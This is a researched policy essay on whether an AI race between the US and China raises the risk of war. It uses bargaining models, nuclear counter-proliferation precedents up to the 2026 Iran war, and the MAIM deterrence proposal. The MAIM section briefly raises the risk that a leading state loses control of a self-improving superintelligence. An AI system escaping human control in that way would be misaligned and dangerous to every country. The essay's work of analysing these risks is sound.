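# The risk of war from AI races, and how to count it in the humanitarian case for speed

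## How a technology race can lead to war

In an AI race, states hurry their work on artificial intelligence because each fears that another will reach powerful systems first. Scholars worry most about the race between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, and President Donald Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both as signs that many Americans believe a race is already on. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to the most powerful systems, so the race may so far be mostly an American perception.

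People who want AI to move faster often give a humanitarian reason. Disease and poverty kill people every day, and capable AI could speed up medical research and the economic growth that pays for clinics and clean water, so the sooner it arrives, the more lives it saves. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think a decade could well bring a century's worth of technological progress if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. But this reasoning includes only the deaths that speed prevents. If hurrying also makes a war between great powers more likely, the deaths from that war should be counted too.

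Advanced AI could also make war less likely, and Rendall and colleagues list several ways this might happen. Growth could make scarcity a weaker motive for conflict, and AI could help inspectors monitor arms control agreements or give governments new ways to bind themselves to their promises. Whether AI would raise or lower the risk of war is therefore an open question, and answering it requires some idea of how a technology race could lead to war.

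### The terms

Acceleration means advancing the frontier of AI faster than it otherwise would, through policy, spending or the removal of restraints. A country can accelerate without racing anybody, for instance because it wants the medicines AI might help develop. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Experts disagree about how near these are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers say it has already arrived.

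Strategists are alarmed by how quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation might help to build a better one, and a small lead could quickly become a huge one. Some writers think the leading state could then win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that this is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. They argue, however, that a government that believes its rival is about to gain such a lead may act on that belief even if it is false.

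Such action could take the form of a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to strike. An example would be bombing a data centre because the AI trained there might disarm the attacker in five years. A preemptive attack is aimed at a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike, for instance because it is fuelling its missiles. The Royal Australian Air Force's definitions draw the same distinction, between stopping an adversary from acquiring a capability and responding to an obvious threat.

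### Why states fight when both would lose

War is harder to explain than people tend to assume, because fighting damages both sides. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and "go to war", which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, such as $50 each. Likewise, whenever war between states destroys something, some settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching it.

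Private information can lead to war. Suppose two players are dividing $100 and each is sure of winning a war over it. Each values war at $80 after costs, so no division can satisfy both. Rational players who knew the same facts would not disagree so badly about their chances, but states hide facts about their forces and have reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. AI might make such disagreements over relative strength worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, that tests of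 its abilities are imprecise, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks.

Fear can set two states against each other even when neither wants anything the other has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The large navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also seize Germany's colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. The harm the dilemma does depends largely on how badly a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and was cheated. A state that could survive a rival's head start can wait and see. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union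 get ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. States that believe the winner of an AI race will gain a decisive strategic advantage are in the supporters' position, because they expect that the runner-up would never get another chance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which states race to AGI even though each expects a net loss from doing so, counting the risks of misaligned AI and global ruin. They race because finishing second would be even worse. The paper uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI first, not attacking anyone. The result depends on the payoffs chosen for the model, and it fits poorly with the possibility that China is not racing very hard.

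Fearon argued that the security dilemma explains why two states arm and distrust each other, but not why they fail to strike a bargain before fighting. His answer is the commitment problem. No court or police force can hold a state to its word, so a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. In his account, a declining state may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a fair chance, even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

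Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared what Russia would do with its growing military power in the Balkans, where it could endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push harder. The fear of decline made Germany much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think this logic alone produced the First World War, because Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

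Preemptive attacks have a similar structure. Fearon compares two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight it out, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peace can last. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the gunslinger and the declining state face essentially the same problem. A gunslinger who holds fire gives the other the chance to shoot first, which is itself a sudden loss of power. In both cases, a large and fast shift in power breaks the bargain.

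Promises about AI look especially hard to believe. Patell and Guest, writing about the United States, give two reasons. First, how a country behaves while others can restrain it reveals little about how it would behave with overwhelming power. Second, leaders and their aims change, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it.

### A worked example

A simple example illustrates the commitment problem. A declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 100 now and 400 later. If they fight today, the winner keeps the prize permanently. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning, and fighting reduces its payoff by 10 either way, so war now is worth 0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240 to it.

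The rising state can offer at most the whole of the present prize, worth 100. Later, as the stronger party, it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 5% by that time, this is 0.05 × 400 − 10 = 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to the declining state, against 240 for war, so it attacks.

War leaves both sides worse off than an even division of the 500 would. If the rising state also loses 10 by fighting, each side expects 240 from war, while an even division would give each 250. For that division, the rising state would have to give up 100 now and 150 later. It would gladly promise this today, but once it can expect to win nineteen wars out of twenty, it will have no reason to hand over the 150, and its rival knows this. In Powell's version of the bargain, the declining state does slightly better,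 because it keeps whatever the rising state could not profitably take by force. That raises the value of peace to the declining state to 130, still far less than the 240 it expects from war.

Suppose instead that the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 40%. Fighting later would be worth 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150, so it can get 100 + 150 = 250 from peace. That is more than the 240 it would get by fighting now, so it need not fight. It goes to war only if the loss of power is large enough to push its chance below 37.5%.

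The cost of war matters just as much. If war costs 300, as a nuclear war might, fighting now is worth 250 − 300 = −50. That is worse than giving up the whole prize, so the declining state keeps the peace however steep its decline. Even if its chance of winning is about to fall to 5%, the state does better to accept the 100 on offer whenever war costs more than 150.

Powell derived a general rule of the same kind. If states care enough about the future, the declining state fights whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war destroys half or more, no jump is enough. The jump also has to come within a single round of bargaining. If the same shift is spread over many rounds, the rising state can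 concede enough in each round to keep its rival from fighting. The pace of AI progress matters in this model because it affects how much of the shift happens in one round.

The model is simpler than any real crisis. It assumes that both states know the odds, now and later, but a government that wrongly believed its rival was on the verge of superintelligence would make the same calculation and attack for no reason. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears all the losses from its wars. Fearon deliberately left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought such leaders were very important in practice. Finally, the model allows only peace or all-out war, whereas a government worried about a rival's data centre could use malware or a saboteur, deny everything, and hope that its losses stay small. The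 example implies that attacks are tempting when the attacker expects to lose little, but the model leaves out the retaliation that might follow.

Such a model also cannot predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given crisis ends in fighting is close to a matter of chance. The model can still help identify what should raise or lower the risk, above all the expected shift in power and the cost of fighting.

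### Three routes to war

The dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe can be grouped into three ways an AI race could lead to war. The most direct is an attack on a rival's AI projects, by missile, malware or sabotage, to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. This is the clearest case of the declining state's choice. They see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may fail to destroy the programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

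An AI race could also lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between China and the United States. The island is itself a source of power, like the Golan Heights in Fearon's example, where a side that gives up ground today bargains from a weaker position tomorrow. Powell found that states can usually settle such disputes through a series of small concessions, and that the danger comes when a single concession causes a large, sudden shift in the military balance. Ceding control of Taiwan's chip plants may be a concession of that sort, particularly if both governments believe that AI will decide who is stronger.

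The last route to war is a crisis that begins by accident. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide, and governments in a race may adopt it before they understand its faults. The AI can miss what a human officer would grasp, and an adversary can trick it. False reports, some of them planted by third parties, could reach leaders who already fear a first strike and are therefore quick to fire. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Several governments have since given assurances that they will not leave that decision to AI, but Rendall and colleagues are not confident that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

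## Attacks on nuclear programmes as the closest precedent

As far as anyone knows, no government has attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but during a war that had already begun (AFP, *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war*, 2026). The closest precedent is the history of nuclear weapons. Several times since the 1940s, governments have had to choose between attacking the plants where a rival might make a bomb and accepting that it would have one.

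The plants that make fuel for a bomb are the natural target because the fuel is so hard to make. It can be plutonium, which comes from reactors, or uranium enriched in a separation plant to about 90% U-235. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and only a handful came in peacetime. Governments also planned attacks they never carried out, and these cases help show what makes leaders hold back.

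### China, 1963–64 and 1969

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy came to see a Chinese nuclear test as probably the worst event the 1960s would bring. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs his administration's response from declassified documents. Kennedy raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, without success. After Khrushchev rebuffed later proposals for joint action, American officials drew up contingency plans for unilateral air attacks. In 1963 they also discussed China's programme with General Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan, and the CIA and the Pentagon began to lean towards covert options, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos.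 Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed all this as talk. Burr and Richelson show that it went well beyond talk and that Bundy himself had tried to enlist Soviet diplomats.

The Americans held back for several reasons. Late in 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not threaten major American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia, and that attacking without Moscow would do the United States heavy political damage. His argument relied on the great gap between American and Chinese strength, which he thought even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not close. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives his analysis much of the credit. The analysis impressed the secretary of state,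 Dean Rusk, but Bundy remained attracted to force afterwards. By the late summer of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson faced an election and still had no Soviet partner. Fuhrmann also thinks that officials expected the military consequences of an attack to be too severe.

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. Nobody had died in efforts to prevent it, and President Johnson tacitly decided to accept it. The test surprised American analysts, despite their spy planes and satellites, because it used enriched uranium instead of the plutonium they had expected. An attack aimed only at the expected plutonium works would have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

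Fuhrmann reports that five years later, during the border crisis of 1969, Soviet leaders seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. They were in an armed dispute with China and had reason to fear its growing arsenal. But China now had nuclear weapons, so a strike risked nuclear retaliation as well as a war along a very long border. The Soviet Union did not attack, and China kept its programme. Of all the cases, this one is closest to a decision by the United States or China about whether to attack the other's AI programme, because both sides had nuclear weapons.

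### Osirak and al Kibar

Israel carried out the two best-known attacks on nuclear programmes outside a war with the target country. In 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The reactor was officially civilian and under safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, but this did not reassure the Israelis. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after the raid that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust.

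Israel had less to fear from retaliation than it might have in other years, because Iraq was at war with Iran. Iranian aircraft had lightly damaged Osirak in 1980. Libya wanted to strike Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in return, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but missed.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. The raid badly damaged the reactor, which was not yet running, and Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Syria did not strike back, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel.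 Fuhrmann gives no death toll for this raid.

Iraq and Syria were unusually convenient targets, because each depended on one main facility and neither was close to having a bomb. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India dropped the raid at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that an attack would have led to war between the two countries. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, and William Perry, then secretary of defence, later wrote that the government had been prepared to risk a war. A diplomatic deal ended that crisis. The eleven deaths at Osirak are a poor guide to how many people such attacks might kill, because states that expected a large war were less likely to attack.

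### Iran

Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria. It had several important sites, and Fuhrmann, writing before anyone had bombed them, thought an attacker would have to destroy many of them and might provoke Iran into closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. Sabotage was less risky. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. It slowed enrichment for a time, though experts disagree about how much. It caused no known deaths, and Iran did not go to war over it.

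In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran for twelve days to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran fired missiles at Israel in return. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then operating, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and President Donald Trump claimed to have "obliterated" the programme. Iranian officials put the Iranian dead at a little over 1,000. Al Jazeera's count of the dead included 45 children and teenagers, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

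On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump has long insisted the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But the attackers also killed Iran's supreme leader and other senior officials, so their aims evidently went beyond the nuclear sites.

Iran retaliated across the region, and by late July it had struck 14 countries, including some that had been on friendly terms with it before the war (Grinstein, 2026, *Iran has struck 14 Middle Eastern nations since the war began*). The heaviest fighting wound down in April, and Washington and Tehran reached an interim deal in June, but the deal had collapsed by 21 July, when AP published *Attacks between US and Iran across Mideast overshadow efforts to keep diplomacy* (2026). On 1 December, The American Conservative's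 *Iran War Day 277* still reported damage to oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran blamed on mines and maritime security organisations generally blamed on projectiles.

The number of dead is uncertain. A spokesman for Iran's judiciary put the total at 3,519 on 22 June, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı* (2026). HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had already counted 3,636 by 7 April: 1,701 civilians, 1,221 soldiers and 714 people it could not classify. AFP relayed that count in *Iran reports 3,468 dead in war with US, Israel* (2026), but cautioned that its reporters could not check the figures. Iran's health ministry counted 38 more deaths between 22 June and mid-July, according to Naharnet's *Iran says 38 killed, more than 400 injured in US strikes* (2026). The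 local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, in a single attack on a primary school in Minab.

People also died well beyond Iran. Lebanese authorities counted 1,094 deaths from Israeli strikes within the first month, according to Reuters' *What Is the current death toll from the U.S.–Israel conflict with Iran?* (2026). By early November the American military had lost 23 service members, some to accidents or illness, according to UA.News' *US military death toll in war with Iran rises to 23*. The effort to stop a bomb does not account for all of these deaths, since Israel was also fighting Hezbollah and the attackers had other aims. Even so, the official toll inside Iran alone is more than three hundred times that at Osirak.

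Iran can probably enrich much less uranium than before, but nobody outside the country knows how much progress it has lost. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost daily. Since then, they have been unable to verify the condition or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which is most of the way to bomb grade. In November 2026 the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, though this does not prove that Iran is making a bomb. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has not let the agency inspect it. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

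### When states attack

A few famous cases could mislead, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across the whole record. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear infrastructure of a country without nuclear weapons. They found evidence that three conditions made this more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and conflicting foreign policy interests. According to Fuhrmann, every state without nuclear weapons that suffered such a strike was undemocratic, although Britain, France, India and other democracies had also built or considered building bombs.

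The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate this large would be very unlikely if the true effect were zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same figures. This makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new cases, and attacks on nuclear programmes are so rare that a few of them can strongly affect the estimate.

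Most strikingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported in a working-paper version of the study that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of condemnation kept states from attacking. They found that states would accept substantial costs if they considered the threat serious enough. This fits poorly with the individual cases, since Fuhrmann himself says that cost helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Perhaps the size of the threat determines whether leaders consider an attack, and the expected costs matter more when they decide whether to order it, but the published result does not settle this.

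Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, paid more attention to timing. In their mathematical model, one state can invest in a nuclear programme while another watches its progress imperfectly. If the two cannot strike a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Whether it gets the chance depends on luck in how the programme advances and when the observer finds out. The observer may find out too late and be surprised by the bomb, or it may overestimate the programme and start a war by mistake. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence agrees with their model and contradicts earlier studies.

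Neither Israeli raid fits this picture neatly, since Iraq and Syria were not on the verge of building bombs. Israel may have had a good reason to strike early, because a programme that still depends on a single building is easy to destroy. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that, in the model, measures meant to prevent proliferation, such as better intelligence, stronger attack capabilities or sabotage, may discourage one state from seeking a bomb while encouraging another.

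### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest reason to expect fewer attacks on AI projects is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so their finding that retaliation fails to deter is weak evidence about a strike on either country. There are few cases involving nuclear-armed targets. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered attacking China in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq's missile attack on Dimona is a partial exception, because Iraq was already under heavy attack by an American-led coalition.

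An AI programme is also harder to destroy than a nuclear one. Israel could remove most of Iraq's nuclear capacity by bombing one reactor. Several American and Chinese firms are building powerful AI, and a firm that lost a data centre could still have copies of its trained models elsewhere and engineers who know how to build the next one. Training the largest models takes enormous computing facilities that are expensive to replace and difficult to hide, so an attacker could find targets. But it would have to hit many of them inside a great power, and could not be sure that any of the strikes had achieved much.

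Much AI work is civilian, but that gives it only limited protection from attack. Israel bombed Osirak, a civilian reactor, and in the 1980s Iraq bombed the plant at Bushehr, which was meant to generate electricity. Because a civilian reactor can also yield plutonium, Israel judged Osirak by what it believed Saddam Hussein intended. A government might judge a rival's commercial AI laboratory the same way, since the same model might be able to design medicines and find holes in military networks. Attackers would also face a weaker legal taboo. Fuhrmann notes that an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions specifically prohibits attacks on nuclear plants, whereas a data centre has only the general protection that the laws of war give to civilian property.

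It is harder to say whether the difficulty of measuring AI progress makes an attack more or less likely. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and compare its enrichment with the level needed for a bomb, but AI has no comparable measure. Leaders who cannot tell how close a rival is may hesitate, as they might have done over China if they had known how poor their intelligence was, or they may assume the worst. In Bas and Coe's terms, poor information about AI could lead to either a surprise or a mistaken war.

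Leaders' beliefs about the stakes could make an attack much more likely. Robert Johnson recommended patience in 1963 because he expected the United States to remain far stronger than China even after China had the bomb. American or Chinese leaders would not have this reassurance if they thought that the first state to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else. They would face the commitment problem in its most severe form. But leaders could overestimate the power of AI, as they may have overestimated what the bomb would let a rival do. Fuhrmann points to research on more than 200 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear-armed states were no better than others at blackmailing their adversaries.

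The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified also make an American attack look more likely than a Chinese one. The United States and China fought each other in the Korean War, their interests conflict, and China is the autocracy of the two. But it is unclear how much a war that ended in 1953 should still count, and a pattern drawn from small states without nuclear weapons might not apply.

Sabotage complicates this comparison, because Stuxnet suggests that a state can damage a rival's programme with malware without starting a war. But Iran was not a nuclear power and the damage was limited. A Chinese or American government that believed its future was at stake might react very differently.

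### Whether attacks buy time

Attacks usually destroy equipment, but that does not necessarily delay a bomb. An Allied air raid on the Norwegian heavy water plant in November 1943 set production back by a few months. Fuhrmann, drawing on his other research with Kreps, says there is evidence that past strikes delayed the programmes they hit, but acknowledges that scholars still disagree about how much the strike on Osirak achieved.

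Israel's raid on Osirak removed the reactor that most observers considered the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. Yet in 1991 American aircraft had to bomb numerous Iraqi nuclear sites, and they left others untouched partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. In 1993 American missiles hit an enrichment plant that had survived the Gulf War largely intact. The raid may have delayed the programme by several years, but it may also have led Saddam Hussein to spread it out and hide it. Nobody can say for certain whether the raid slowed the programme overall, because nobody knows how fast Iraq would have moved without it.

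The bombing of Iran in 2025 led to a second war within nine months, and inspectors now know less than they did before the first. Iran has lost plants that would have helped it build a bomb, if it wanted one, but it has gained a motive to build one secretly. China, which nobody attacked, built its bomb roughly as fast as its scientists could, and the United States adapted.

Software and expertise would survive an attack on an AI programme, so the attack would be hard to carry out and would probably cause a shorter delay than an attack on a reactor. The victim would also have strong reasons to rebuild quickly and in secret. But a leader who believed that the race would be won by a few months might attack even while expecting the rival to recover.

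## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects (MAIM)

Some strategists think that the prospect of attacks on AI projects could help keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate them through superintelligence, and that a state that understands this will not try. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Their strategy also covers keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rival states,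 but MAIM bears most directly on war.

### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could answer them, because its AI scientists and engineers would be better than any human ones. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defend this claim. They mention missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, and say that such a state might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. The danger depends on how far one state's AI is ahead, since neither China nor the United States could dominate the other if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI. So Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, because it could widen the gap very quickly.

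A rival could not safely wait to see how the leader would behave. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, which is another instance of the commitment problem. The rival would also have to fear that the leader might lose control of its superintelligence. That would endanger every country, so even an ally might object to a recursion.

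AI projects are also exposed to attack. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Many laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on the data centres. A government planning a bid for dominance should therefore expect to lose its project before it succeeds, and may decide not to start.

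Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage one another's AI projects, so MAIM is the default. They also advise governments to preserve this situation and make it safer. Someone could accept the description and reject the advice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs the two. A commenter who defended the paper under their article agreed that it could have been clearer.

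Governments clearly spy on each other's AI laboratories, but there is still no known case of the kind of attack that MAIM predicts. This weakens the claim that MAIM already describes how governments behave. If MAIM is in force, either deterrence is working so well that nobody has had to act, or nobody has yet come close enough to the danger. But governments may instead not take the danger seriously, and the evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

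### Measures to keep it stable

Without safeguards, the threat of sabotage could easily turn into a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent this. One is an escalation ladder, an understood sequence of responses that runs from mild, covert interference to open attacks, possibly on targets unrelated to AI. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published an essay by David Abecassis on the proposal. *Refining MAIM* argues that a ladder lets the racing state back down early and lets the other side find out whether a small attack is enough.

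*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable, and distinguish these from ordinary uses of AI, to prevent attacks on data centres that only run services such as chatbots. Inspections, some of them AI-assisted, could supplement espionage. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war.

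Another measure is for states to leave their own AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A state that put its data centres in bunkers might feel free to race, just as a superpower that could shield itself from retaliation might feel free to attack. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a supporter of MAIM might oppose giving laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker protection lets a rival see what they are doing and makes the rival less likely to resort to missiles.

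It would be hard to ask any government to leave a laboratory open to the best foreign spies. Doing so without also letting in criminals would be difficult, and the same strategy also aims to keep AI from terrorists. Two proposals from RAND, an American policy research organisation, favour resilience instead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack anyone else's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes resilience as a way to deter conflict. Hendrycks would expect a rival to see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

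### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, countries may own nuclear weapons but face retaliation if they launch them, whereas AI development has no comparably obvious trigger. A company can add chips and automate its research a little at a time, and no single addition may seem worth a crisis, a problem that strategists call salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human researchers would clearly justify a response. That extreme case would be clear if anyone could see it, but a laboratory would probably reach it gradually.

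A government can also usually detect a nuclear missile attack in time to react, and knows who launched it. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but from outside, an AI that is redesigning itself looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, a government would need spies, intercepted messages or the rival's cooperation.

The threat of sabotage also deters less than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that starts a nuclear war against a rival with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, can expect to end up far worse off than if it had done nothing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, observe that a state that voluntarily halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme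 a rival destroys. A state threatened with sabotage therefore might as well continue its programme and hope that the sabotage fails.

That objection slightly overstates the case. A state that tries and fails has also wasted money, suffered an attack and risked something worse. MIRI adds that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble with a high chance of failure, even if the prize were large enough to justify it on paper. But a state that has lost a data centre still wants the AI it was building there, and now knows that its rival is willing to attack.

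Sabotage can be repeated, unlike a full-scale nuclear war, so one mistaken attack on a data centre need not be catastrophic. But deterrence that relies on repeated attacks is closer to a long, low-level conflict. In two war games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other covertly while both continued to make progress, only more slowly. Abecassis, who reports this for MIRI, had not yet seen a game in which attacks stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent later attacks, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

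Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the comparison with MAD. MAIM, they say, works by stopping a project before it becomes dangerous, so it does not require the victim to survive a first strike or even to know who carried out the sabotage. It also needs to last only some years, until states can agree on something better. They call it "preemption", though most of the attacks they describe would be preventive. Mazarr objects that MAIM relies on each side's readiness to strike first, whereas Cold War stability came from neither side being able to gain by doing so.

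Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That programme continued through years of sabotage and threats, and the second war with Iran began five months after they wrote. The case shows that states will use force against a programme they fear, but it is a discouraging example of deterrence.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt the argument, starting with its first step. AI might advance steadily enough that no country gets far ahead. In 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. China could probably also steal a leading American model, since a trained model is a set of files that spies can copy. And a country with well-protected nuclear weapons might still be able to retaliate against a rival that had superintelligence, in which case the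 rival would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

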